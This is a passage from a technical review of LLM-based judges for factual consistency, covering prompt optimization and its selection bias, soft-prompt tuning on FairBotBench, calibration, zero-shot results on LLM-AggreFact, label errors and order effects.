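2. It uses each draft to rate the whole labelled set and keeps the drafts whose ratings correlate best with the labels.
3. It shows GPT-4 examples on which a draft's ratings differ strongly from the labels, and asks for a revision.
4. It tests the revisions together with the drafts it kept, and selects the criteria $C$ with the highest correlation.

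In symbols, the last step is

$$C^* = \arg\max_C \operatorname{corr}\big(\text{ratings given } C,\ \text{human labels}\big)$$

For most tasks, the number of examples in each drafting prompt made little difference, and 8 to 12 were enough. The table gives Spearman correlations for consistency, all with GPT-4.

| Set | No criteria | AutoCalibrate, no revision | AutoCalibrate | G-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
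| QAGS-CNN | 0.649 | 0.724 | 0.744 | 0.685 |
| QAGS-XSum | 0.637 | 0.651 | 0.662 | 0.537 |
| SummEval | 0.466 | – | 0.500 | 0.507 |

On QAGS-CNN, most of the gain came from the first drafts. The 0.025 gain on QAGS-XSum is small, since a correlation of this size has a standard error of nearly 0.04 on 239 summaries. The starting prompt had no criteria, so the comparison shows that criteria help but not that GPT-4 writes better ones than a person would. On SummEval, AutoCalibrate did about as well as G-Eval, which uses human-written criteria.

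Later optimizers revise more of the prompt. *PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested several on labels for bias, toxicity and personalization, and none was best in every setting. One of them, GEPA, has a language model read records of the judge's work and propose revisions. GEPA keeps candidate prompts that do well on different subsets of the data, even if their average score is not the highest. *HPSS* (2025) uses a genetic search that also varies the rating scale and the order of the prompt's parts.

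Results on tasks closer to factual consistency are mixed. *A Comparative Study of DSPy Teleprompter Algorithms for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sarmah, Tiwari and colleagues, 2024) found that optimized prompts could beat other methods at matching human hallucination labels. But *RAGalyst* (2025) found no gain over a handwritten prompt for judging whether a passage contains the answer to a question. It tried two optimizers from the DSPy library. COPRO has a model propose new instructions and builds on the ones that score best, while MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples. The resulting prompts had Spearman correlations of 0.670 and 0.669, with standard errors of 0.05. Adding two labelled examples to the handwritten prompt gave 0.632.

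An optimizer can also change the criterion without anyone noticing. One automatically written prompt in *When Gradients Collide* (2026) defines consistency by whether the summary "contradicts any claim in the source text". By this definition, a summary could include a made-up acquittal for Charney and still get full marks, because nothing in the article contradicts it. The prompt penalizes unsupported claims under relevance instead.

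### The best prompt looks better than it is

Any search that keeps the highest-scoring prompt favours prompts that were lucky on the labelled set. Suppose $K$ prompts all have the same true correlation $r$ with human labels. The best measured correlation will be about

$$r + s \times z_K$$

where $s$ is the typical random error specific to each prompt and $z_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 prompts, 2.51 for 100 and 3.14 for 720. With a true correlation of 0.45 and 100 labelled summaries, the standard error is about 0.08. Prompts tested on the same summaries share some of that error, so suppose $s$ is half of it, or 0.04. The best of 100 equally good prompts would then appear to score 0.55. The table shows how much the winner's score is inflated for other sizes, under the same assumptions.

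| Labelled summaries | Best of 10 prompts | Best of 100 | Best of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 320 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Many of the reported gains from better wording are no larger than this. The bias is the same whether a person or a program does the searching. One participant in the Eval4NLP competition submitted scores for the practice set 417 times, and the organizers limited test set submissions to ten a day to prevent the same kind of searching there.

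PrExMe's second phase was meant to reduce this selection bias. On SummEval, Llama 3 70B's best result fell from 0.442 in the first phase to 0.252 in the second. But selection bias is probably only part of the reason, because the model's best first-phase prompt was not one of the nine carried forward. Platypus2's best result fell only from 0.519 to 0.504. The second-phase figures are still slightly too high, because each is the best of several results on the same data.

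The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of labels and report its score on a second set that is large enough and used only once. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) used 20 labelled samples to improve a judge and 10 to check it, and agreement with people rose from 0.80 to 0.86. Scores were given in steps of 0.5, so across ten samples that gain amounts to little more than one step in total for each quality rated.

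### The same labels as prompt tuning, used differently

Prompt search and prompt tuning can use the same labelled summaries, and both need separate test data. Prompt search uses the labels mostly to compute one score for each candidate prompt, though AutoCalibrate also shows individual errors to GPT-4. Prompt tuning gets more information from each label, because the gradient indicates how to change every number in the soft prompt. CoP's learned prompt needed labels for individual words, while AutoCalibrate used only ratings of whole summaries.

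A prompt found by search is easier to inspect than a soft prompt because it is written in words. Someone reading the instruction about contradictions could see that it leaves out unsupported additions and correct it, while the same mistake in a soft prompt would show up only in the judge's answers. A text prompt can also be used with any other model, although PrExMe's results suggest that the output format may need to be chosen again.

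## Soft prompts on open judge models: the FairBotBench study of 2026

In *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (November 2026), Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues trained soft prompts to rate a shopping chatbot's replies for bias, toxicity and personalization. The study did not cover factual consistency, but it is the most careful recent test of prompt tuning for judge models. It was a controlled test on current open models, with several checks that the CoP experiment lacked.

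### The data and the controls

The ratings come from FairBotBench, a set of artificial conversations between customers and an online shop's chatbot. Janusko, Bochnia and colleagues (2025) generated neutral dialogues, expanded them into more problematic versions, and had people annotate them in several stages. Ratings run from 1 to 5, and 5 is always the best score, so a toxicity score of 5 means that the reply is completely polite.

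The 2026 study used 9,615 turns for training and 1,941 for testing, where a turn is a customer's message and the chatbot's reply. It tested four frozen models: Qwen 3.5 at 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters, Llama 3.2 at 1 billion, and Llama 3.1 at 8 billion. Each combination of model and quality had its own soft prompt of 32 vectors. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose vectors have width 4,096, each soft prompt contains 131,072 numbers, or about 0.0016% of the model's parameter count.

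In the main condition, the model received the trained vectors and a short written rubric defining each score. Four other conditions help explain the results.

| Condition | Written text | Vectors | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | short rubric | none | starting point |
| Untrained vectors | short rubric | untrained, ten seeds | does merely disturbing the input help? |
| Longer guideline | annotators' guideline | none | would better wording be enough? |
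| Vectors only | no rubric | trained | can the vectors convey the task by themselves? |

Two hosted models from OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.4 mini, served as reference judges.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Janusko and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which other studies have used to compare human annotators. In this case the two raters are the judge model and the human label. The formula is

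$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the average disagreement between the two ratings of the same reply. $D_e$ is the average disagreement between any two ratings drawn at random from all replies. For numerical ratings, a common measure of disagreement is the squared difference, so 5 against 1 counts 16 times as much as 5 against 4.

Suppose people rate four replies 5, 5, 4 and 2. The table shows how four imaginary judges would do.

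| Judge | Ratings | $D_o$ | $D_e$ | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One point too low | 4, 4, 3, 1 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.75 |
| Scale reversed | 1, 1, 2, 4 | 10.0 | 5.7 | −0.75 |
| Always 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10.5 | 6.9 | −0.53 |
| Always 4 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 0.13 |

The judge that is one point too low has a Pearson correlation of 1 with the human ratings, but alpha also penalizes the offset. The judge that always answers 1 gives no information about the replies, yet its alpha is strongly negative because 1 is far below the human average of 4. Always answering 4 gives an alpha slightly above zero here and very close to zero in a large sample.

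With two raters, alpha can fall almost to −1. Social scientists commonly ask for an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8.

### Large gains from a poor starting point

The soft prompts raised alpha for all 12 combinations of model and quality. Qwen 3.5 0.8B had the largest gains, with alpha rising from −0.762 to 0.746 on bias and from −0.754 to 0.735 on toxicity. The tuned judges' average error ranged from 0.35 to 0.82 points, compared with 0.89 to 2.64 for the baselines.

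Janusko and colleagues describe the baseline model's ratings as collapsed, meaning concentrated on very few values, so its score of −0.762 does not necessarily mean that it had learned the opposite of the task. If agreement is calculated from squared differences, a judge that gave every reply the same rating would score −0.762 if that rating were about 2.5 standard deviations of the human ratings away from their average. Much of the initial deficit could therefore have come from the model giving most replies ratings at the wrong end of the scale.

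The short rubric was also easy to misread. It names "toxicity" as the quality to evaluate and ends with "Toxicity score:", which suggests that a high number means a toxic reply, but under the definitions above it, a high number means the opposite. Llama 3.1 8B partly inverted the toxicity scale for this or a similar reason.

The longer guideline specifies that ratings go from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) and are based on whether the language is polite, professional and respectful. With this guideline and no training, Qwen 3.5 9B's alpha on toxicity rose from −0.398 to 0.757. This is one of the largest effects of wording in any of the experiments on judge models, so the trained vectors' gains over the short rubric greatly overstate how much of the improvement requires training. The trained vectors did even better than the longer guideline, although they were used with the short rubric. Nobody trained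 vectors for use with the longer guideline, so it is unclear how much they would add to a good text prompt.

Untrained vectors also sometimes improved on the worst baselines, possibly because any disturbance can stop a model from repeating one rating. The effect varied a lot with the random seed. Trained vectors beat untrained ones in every case except Llama 3.2 1B on bias when training started from random numbers.

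Qwen 3.5 9B ended up ahead of both GPT models on all three qualities, while Llama 3.2 1B stayed behind both. Qwen had thousands of labels from which to learn these annotators' habits, and the GPT models served only as untuned references, so the result doesn't make Qwen a better judge in general.

For each model and quality, the published figures use either random numbers or text embeddings as starting values, whichever scored better on the test set. This probably biases the figures only slightly. By the formula for the best of several equally good prompts, choosing between two inflates the score by about 0.56 times the random error. The standard deviation over three training seeds was at most 0.015 for Qwen 3.5 9B, which would inflate its scores by less than 0.01. For Llama 3.2 1B on personalization, it was 0.09, which would inflate the score by about 0.05.

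The study doesn't compare soft prompts with LoRA, which is a bigger gap. LoRA did much better than soft prompts in PEFT-Bench and in the experiment on numerical claims, and 9,615 labelled turns are enough to train it well. The study shows that soft prompts can work well on these models, but gives no reason to choose them over LoRA for accuracy.

### Recalibration or new ability?

Janusko and colleagues think the vectors largely recalibrate the judge. In their view, the frozen model can already distinguish rude replies from polite ones, and training adjusts its scores to match the direction of the scale, where people draw the line between a 3 and a 4, and how much weight they give to different cues. They add that the experiments cannot rule out that the vectors also supply new information about the task.

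This seems to explain much of the improvement, but moving a collapsed judge's ratings to the human average only raises alpha to about zero. If alpha uses squared differences, a positive alpha also cannot exceed the Pearson correlation in a large sample. An alpha of 0.746 would then require a correlation at least that high, so the tuned 0.8-billion-parameter model must distinguish good replies from bad ones. We don't know how well it could do so before training.

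The obvious way to find out is to recalibrate the ratings without touching the model. Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, compared 17 ways of doing this. Their preferred method, quantile matching, converts a judge's rating $j$ into

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_J(j)\big)$$

where $F_J$ gives the share of the judge's ratings at or below a value and $F_H$ does the same for human ratings. If the judge gives 20% of texts a 2 or lower and people give 20% of them a 3 or lower, a 2 from the judge becomes a 3.

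The test covered four frozen judges, including GPT-5 and Kimi K3, and five datasets, one of them SummEval with G-Eval's prompts. Fourteen of the 17 methods significantly reduced the judges' errors, but the median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 before and after. Quantile matching cannot change the order of the ratings, and even the methods that can did not change the correlation.

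FairBotBench needs the same control. If calibrating the baseline's ratings on the training set brought its alpha close to that of the soft prompt, recalibration would be enough to explain the soft prompt's advantage. A rise in rank correlation would suggest that the soft prompt did more than recalibrate, unless the baseline had simply reversed the scale, which could easily be checked by subtracting each of its ratings from 6.

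Converting a judge's ratings cannot help if the judge gives every reply the same number. G-Eval's weighted mean might still separate those replies, so calibrating it would be fairer than calibrating the most likely rating.

In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) give better evidence that vectors can do more than recalibrate scores. They trained a linear classifier on a frozen model's internal activations to predict whether an answer to a question was wrong. They then trained a few input vectors together with the classifier and compared the two versions by ROC AUC. Recalibration cannot raise ROC AUC because it depends only on the order of the scores.

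| Detector model | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Medical exams (MedQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.766 → 0.793 | 0.821 → 0.879 | 0.514 → 0.519 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.762 → 0.856 | 0.776 → 0.839 | 0.700 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.755 → 0.868 | 0.704 → 0.783 | 0.737 → 0.838 |

Every gain was larger than chance would explain, except the smallest model's gain on medical exams. The vectors therefore changed what the linear classifier could extract from the activations. The information may already have been there in a form the classifier could not use, so whether this counts as new ability depends partly on how ability is defined.

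### What a prompt can teach in theory

Some of this follows from the view of pretraining in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025). The paper treats a pretrained model as a predictor that has learned many tasks and infers the current one from its input. A prompt can then supply evidence for the right task, but if that task is unlike anything in pretraining, the model may have learned nothing suitable to select.

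They tested this with small networks trained to predict flips of coins that could have any chance of landing heads. Adapting such a network to a coin that lands heads 20% of the time only requires telling it which coin to expect. With a soft prompt of six vectors, the network predicted this coin optimally, but with the best sequence of six ordinary flips it did not. This makes sense because an ideal predictor that has seen one head and five tails gives heads a probability of (1 + 1)/(6 + 2), or 25%, and no other six flips bring it closer to 20%.

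Adapting the network to a mixture of two coins, one with a 20% chance of heads and one with an 80% chance, was harder. After ten heads in a row, the original predictor assigns another head a probability of 11/12, or about 92%. The correct probability can never be above 80%, because neither coin has a higher chance of heads than that. Soft prompts improved the predictions but could not make them optimal, while training the weights could.

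These networks have a single layer and a two-symbol vocabulary, so the results suggest what might limit a large model but do not prove that it has the same limits. They imply that a model judging summaries probably needs a separate soft prompt for each annotation standard. The QAGS and XSumFaith labels differ on whether a detail from an article's opening sentence is supported, so a single prompt trained on both sets would have to be a compromise.

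### Answer format and hallucination

Two studies from June 2026 trained soft prompts for other purposes. In *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation*, Erkan, Boll and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop benchmarks from marking correct answers wrong because of their format. For example, a model that has not been trained to follow instructions might write "It is Berlin" when the benchmark accepts only "#### Berlin".

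They trained ten vectors for 80 steps, using about 640 examples, on each of seven models and seven datasets. In a blog post with the same title, Erkan reports that the share of answers in the right format rose to 90–100%, while the share with the right content stayed flat. Training the vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model took about a minute and a half.

This supports the calibration reading of FairBotBench by showing that a soft prompt can correct how a model answers long before it changes the model's knowledge. But the training was kept short so that the vectors would learn nothing else, so the flat line does not show what longer training would do. The result also suggests a simple precaution for tests of judge models, which is to check that the model can give its answer in the required form. Some of what looks like poor judgment in a small open model may be an inability to do this.

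The other study, *Towards Lightweight Reliability*, aimed to reduce hallucination in a model's own answers. The model answers factual questions without a source document, and a hallucination is a false or unsupported answer. The training loss rewards correct answers and "I don't know", and penalizes the probability of a known false answer. At first it puts more weight on "I don't know", then gradually shifts towards correct answers to keep the model from becoming too cautious. Another term discourages large departures from the frozen model's predictions.

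Hallucination rates fell in eight of ten tests, which covered two models and five datasets. With Gemma 3 12B, the reductions ranged from 0.9 to 4.3 percentage points, and correct answers rose by at most 1.3 points. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rate rose slightly on two datasets but fell from 52.0% to 41.3% on another, where a written instruction to plan before answering did just as well (40.7%). Each test had at most 500 questions, so most of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Removing parts of the loss made the results worse, which suggests the training details mattered, but the gains are modest for such an elaborate method.

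### From toxicity to support by a source

The finding that applies best to factual consistency is that low agreement can come from misunderstanding the ratings. ChatGPT, for example, gave a supported summary a lower rating because it left out details. Labelled examples could teach a model not to do this, and a soft prompt is one way to use them. A soft prompt could also teach the model whether these annotators accept true details that are missing from the article, or how serious an error must be before they lower a rating.

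It is much less clear whether the vectors would help a model find an error it had overlooked. A judge can usually recognize toxicity from the reply alone, and the toxicity prompt in FairBotBench leaves out the customer's profile. To judge "Charney was cleared last year", a model has to find the relevant passage in a long article and notice that one verb is wrong. If it internally assesses that sentence the same way as "Charney was ousted last year", changing the scale will not separate them.

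Personalization is closer to factual consistency because the judge has to compare the reply with the customer's profile. Soft prompts helped here too, and even the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model overtook both GPT judges. This is encouraging, but personalization has a looser standard. A reply can earn a high rating by using a few details from a short profile, while a single unsupported detail makes a summary inconsistent.

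The number of labels is another obstacle. FairBotBench provided several times as many training items as a typical consistency dataset has summaries, and CoP's much smaller training set had word-level labels.

Some evidence suggests that what the vectors learn can transfer to new data. Janusko and colleagues tested the toxicity judges trained on FairBotBench on ToxiGen, machine-generated text designed to include implicit hate speech. Three of the four untuned models had a negative alpha. Tuning improved all four, with Qwen 3.5 9B reaching 0.619 and Llama 3.1 8B 0.410, though even the best result is below the usual threshold for tentative conclusions. Part of the improvement may come from learning that 5 means "not toxic", which would help on any dataset with the same scale, rather than from recognizing toxic language.

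The ability to detect wrong answers transferred less well. Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of their datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B. With the trained vectors, ROC AUC was 0.625 on general knowledge, 0.527 on medical exams and 0.516 on mathematics, where guessing would score 0.5. On mathematics, the classifier did better without the vectors, at 0.568. These datasets differ more than two sets of news summaries would, and the task is to judge whether an answer is true rather than whether a source supports it. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a soft prompt trained on one kind of document will work on another.

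### Describing the vectors in words

A soft prompt can't be read directly, which makes a trained judge harder to trust, but the "vectors only" condition gives indirect evidence of what the prompt has learned. Qwen 3.5 9B's ratings agreed with people's slightly better without the written rubric than with it, by 0.028 to 0.082 depending on the quality being rated. The small gain may be due to this condition restricting the model's output to valid ratings, but the vectors had clearly captured most of the task. Llama 3.1 8B relied more on the text, and its alpha on toxicity fell from 0.752 to 0.583 without the rubric.

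Looking up the words closest to each vector is an unreliable way to find out what it does. Earlier researchers found soft prompts that performed well even though the nearest words were arbitrary or contradicted the task. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced InSPEcT, a method that has the model describe the whole soft prompt instead.

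1. A program runs the frozen model on the soft prompt and saves the activations at one layer.
2. It gives the same model a text containing several task descriptions, followed by a row of placeholder tokens.
3. At a chosen layer, it replaces the activations of the placeholders with the saved ones.
4. The model continues the text, ideally with a description of the task that the soft prompt was trained for.

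One description of a soft prompt trained to classify film reviews was "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". The descriptions generally improved as the soft prompt became more accurate. The descriptions for one dataset, where training had gone badly, were too poor to include in the main results.

InSPEcT also found signs of bias in soft prompts. Ramati and colleagues trained ten of them on SNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Some words in SNLI are misleading clues to the answer, such as "outside", which is more common in sentences that do follow. When such a word appeared in a prompt's description, the model tended to overpredict the answer associated with it, and when no such word appeared, there was no bias on average. A similar check might reveal that a consistency judge had learned to treat copied phrases as evidence of consistency,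 though nobody seems to have tried it.

The method is hard to use. Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, found that most choices of layers produced nonsense, and searching all 1,024 combinations took about 25 minutes per task. They instead used LoRA to train a version of Llama 3.1 8B to translate soft prompts into text, with several hundred tasks and their written instructions as training examples.

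They then used the translations as text prompts on new tasks. The translations retained about 32% of the soft prompts' performance, compared with 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions. The 32% figure understates the quality of the translations, because the tasks' original instructions did only a little better. Much of the soft prompts' advantage must have come from something missing from those instructions, such as the exact form of the expected answers.

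The translator learned from task descriptions, so it can identify a soft prompt's task, such as classifying reviews, but not the features the prompt relies on. This is the main limitation for judge models. For a consistency judge, the translator might correctly identify the task as deciding whether an article supports a summary. It would probably not reveal whether the vectors make the model reject every unsupported statement or only those that contradict the article.

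## Zero-shot judges on the benchmarks of 2025 and 2026

Training a judge is worth the effort only if a written prompt leaves room for improvement. In November 2026, a leading general-purpose model given one instruction reached 79.6% balanced accuracy on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark for checking claims against documents, which matched the best systems on the leaderboard. Mistakes in the human labels explain part of the remaining gap, but models also miss real errors, especially when they have to list every one.

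### LLM-AggreFact in November 2026

LLM-AggreFact combines 11 human-labeled datasets, including summaries of news, meetings, and interviews, as well as long answers to questions. Its test set has 29,320 claims. The leaderboard averages balanced accuracy across the datasets, so a dataset of 358 claims counts as much as one of 16,371.

*GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial checker that puts questions to three models and combines their answers by a fixed rule. Hobbs and Hinson also tested each model alone by asking it once whether the whole document supports the claim. One is an unnamed general-purpose frontier model. The other two are "decision models", a type of product from 2026 that returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The table gives percentages on a sample of 2,992 claims.

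| Judge | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | 79.7 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| Decision model A | 89.5 | 67.8 | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 89.0 | 66.6 | 77.8 |
| GauntletScore, using all three | 82.5 | 77.5 | 80.0 |

GauntletScore's lead over the frontier model is not significant, because the frontier model's score has a margin of error of roughly 1.4 points. Hobbs and Hinson, who founded the company that sells GauntletScore, acknowledge this. They tried only one instruction, so better wording might have raised the frontier model's score. The best published score on the leaderboard on 15 November was 79.45, from nimble-v4-max, a decision model with 27 billion parameters.

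Judges with similar balanced accuracy can make very different errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries are unsupported. At the rates in the table, the frontier model would reject about 80 of them along with 183 supported ones, so 30% of its rejections would be right. Decision model A would reject 68 unsupported summaries and 95 supported ones, so 42% of its rejections would be right. Someone who has to read every rejected summary might prefer decision model A, although it misses more unsupported ones.

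Scores also depend heavily on the kind of text. The frontier model scored 91.2 on REVEAL, which tests steps in chains of reasoning, and 90.4 on one set of long answers. It scored only 75.0 on CNN/DailyMail summaries, 76.5 on XSum and 76.8 on interviews. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to experts' questions, it scored 60.3, and the six leading systems on the leaderboard all scored between 59.0 and 60.6. The labels or the supplied documents may be limiting these scores, since such different systems score nearly the same.

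### Listing each unsupported fact

An editor can't tell from a yes-or-no verdict what to fix. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked models to describe every inconsistency in a summary. In one example, the source gives the ages of Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin as 38 and 39, and puts the Moon landing four days after the July 16 launch. The summary gives both ages as 39 and the landing date as July 16, so a full answer lists two errors.

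Peisakhovsky and colleagues took their data from DeFacto, a dataset in which people had explained why a summary was inconsistent. They split these explanations into single errors and corrected the faulty ones. Then they had a language model suggest errors that the annotators had missed, and checked each suggestion by hand. This raised the number of errors from 1,627 to 2,131. Of 500 summaries labeled consistent in DeFacto, 128 contained an error. The finished set has 1,405 summaries, 284 of them consistent.

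GPT-4o matched each model's list of errors against the reference list to score the model. Compared with matches made by people, its matches had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.92. The table shows F1 for five ways of prompting.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| With worked examples | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
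| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Split into facts, then check each | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Yes or no first, then list | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Reasoning helped all four models, and Claude most. Compared with the plain instruction, it raised the share of errors Claude found from 26% to 67%, but lowered the share of its listed errors that were real from 78% to 66%. Asking for a yes or no first gave worse results than reasoning alone because the models passed too many faulty summaries at that step. Even when a perfect filter removed all the consistent summaries, the best F1 was only 0.71, so most of the difficulty lies in finding the errors within a faulty summary.

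Asking a model to list errors can also improve its yes-or-no judgment. Peisakhovsky and colleagues counted a summary as inconsistent if the model listed at least one error, and this gave a higher F1 than asking for a verdict directly. The models caught more of the faulty summaries this way but raised more false alarms. Having to look for every error may make a model check the summary more thoroughly.

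The most common kind of missed error was a true detail that the source did not contain. For example, a source describes a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid without naming it, and the summary correctly names it as Ryugu. To test whether outside knowledge caused these misses, annotators replaced such details with false ones of the same type, such as another asteroid. The model then detected 88.1% of the errors. The test used only errors the model had missed once, so it might have detected a few on a second attempt anyway, but that can hardly explain so large a share. A judge whose training data included Charney's acquittal might therefore accept "cleared by a court" even if the article never mentioned it.

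Many of the false alarms were about details that the summary left out, even though the prompt limited the check to facts stated in the summary. ChatGPT had made the same mistake in 2023. The other frequent mistake was to reject a statement that the source implies but does not state.

These models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. But GPT-5-mini's low F1 on SHAM-Bench suggests that the task had not become easy by then. Results also vary with the prompt. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested gpt-5.4-mini, claude-haiku-4.5 and gemini-3-flash as judges of factual precision. Adding worked examples changed macro-F1 by −0.034 to +0.395, depending on the model and its settings.

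### How often the label is at fault

A judge that disagrees with a label is sometimes right. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SummEval and the CNN/DailyMail half of QAGS, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported passage it found. Two people then reviewed cases where at least one model contradicted the label, covering all 41 in QAGS and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. The table shows how often they overturned the original label.

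| Who contradicted the label | QAGS-CNN | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini only | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash only | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| Both models | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Total | 22 of 41 | 78 of 100 |

The 22 overturned labels are 9.4% of the labels in QAGS-CNN. If they were wrong, a perfect judge would have scored only 90.6% on the original set, and GPT-5 Mini's 86.0% would be 4.6 points below perfect judgment instead of 14.

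Correcting labels does not help every model equally, however. GPT-5 Mini had 33 apparent errors on QAGS-CNN, and 16 of them were the label's fault. But the review also exposed six new ones, where GPT-5 Mini had agreed with a wrong label and only Gemini had objected. Its accuracy rose to 90.2%. Gemini had 29 apparent errors, of which 21 were the label's fault, and gained just one new one, so its accuracy rose from 87.7% to 96.2%. With the old labels the two models seemed about equally good, and with the new ones Gemini was clearly ahead. (The paper also reports accuracy gains on SummEval, but they do not follow from its counts of overturned labels.)

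One reason for faulty labels may be that annotators accept a summary if most of its sentences are right, although by the usual definition one false sentence makes the whole summary inconsistent. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) suspected this in *Averaging Bias*. They had five open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, judge each sentence separately, then combined the verdicts both by a strict rule, which fails a summary if any sentence fails, and by averaging. If two of three sentences pass, the strict rule gives the summary 0 and the average gives it 0.67.

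On two of the four benchmarks, the average correlated better with the human labels than the strict rule did for all five models. On the other two, it did so for three of the five. Mistakes by the models could explain this, because a single false alarm fails a summary under the strict rule. To check this, Zhang and colleagues calculated how many mistakes the models could make without invalidating the comparison, and had a person check 492 sentences. All five models stayed within the limit.

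The more direct evidence comes from summaries that people had labelled consistent although all five models rejected the same sentence or sentences.

| Benchmark | Share of "consistent" summaries affected | Rejected sentences that proved unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact, CNN/DailyMail | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| Other parts of LLM-AggreFact | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

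The 40% figure applies to only 644 texts of two or more sentences, so it does not imply that LLM-AggreFact as a whole is that unreliable. HaluEval provides little evidence about annotators' habits because, according to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), its creators prompted ChatGPT to write the hallucinated items. Zhang and colleagues note that its reference summaries from CNN/DailyMail contain leftover website text.

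If the labels do average over sentences, a lenient judge will agree with them more than a strict one will, and so rank higher on a benchmark. Training on these labels, with a soft prompt or with LoRA, would also teach a model to let single errors pass.

### When an explanation sways the reviewer

The reviews are also open to error, because a model can persuade people of something false. Atasoy and colleagues' two reviewers, who also co-wrote the paper, saw the original label together with both models' reasons and quoted passages. If they could not agree on a case, it was decided by a majority vote in which the two models had two of the five votes. The reviewers chose "hallucinated" in 83% of the QAGS cases and 73% of the SummEval ones. A quoted passage and a confident reason may make a minor difference in wording look like an error, so the 22 overturned labels are better treated as disputed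 than as proven mistakes.

Annotators appear to copy a model's verdict when they see it. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had two experts recheck 624 sentences from UniSumEval, an older dataset whose annotators had seen a language model's verdict. Where the annotators' label was wrong, it matched the model's verdict 95.3% of the time. If the annotators had ignored the model, their mistakes would have matched its verdict only where the model happened to be wrong too. Copying also raises agreement between annotators, so a high agreement score can hide the problem.

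For their own dataset, MSumBench, Min and colleagues showed annotators arguments on both sides. One copy of Llama 3.1 70B generated arguments that the source supported the sentence, another generated arguments that it did not, and a third checked their arguments and suggested a label. The resulting labels had a balanced accuracy of 92.8% when measured against the experts, compared with 80.1% for UniSumEval. The texts and annotators also differed, so the debate may not explain the whole improvement.

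A better test of disputed labels would show reviewers only the source and the summary, and mix in cases where the models and the label agree.

### Reversed comparisons, other domains and other languages

People often use a judge to pick the better of two texts, and its choice should not depend on which one comes first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) tested this with 650 questions and six answers to each. Every judge compared all 15 pairs of answers to each question in both orders. In the easy version, six models of different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table gives the share of pairs on which the verdict changed with the order.

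| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The figures include random variation, since a judge may also give a different verdict when shown the same order twice. Moving from a preference to a tie also counts as a change, which matters when two answers are about equally good. Different people saw the two orders, so the human figures include ordinary disagreement between people.

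Combining three strong models lowered the hard figure only from 25.0% to 24.5%. Having copies of one small model debate each other usually worsened the results. Writing the criteria for a question once and reusing them for every pair helped more, reducing reversals by a relative 16.1%. This suggests that judges' standards often change from one pair to the next.

These were judgments of general quality. A prompt about factual consistency already contains a fixed standard, so reversals may be rarer there. They can't occur when the judge is given one summary at a time, so the problem is more relevant to choosing between several summaries of one article, where the differences can be as small as in the hard version. A simple precaution is to run each comparison in both orders and treat a reversal as a tie, though this doubles the number of judge calls.

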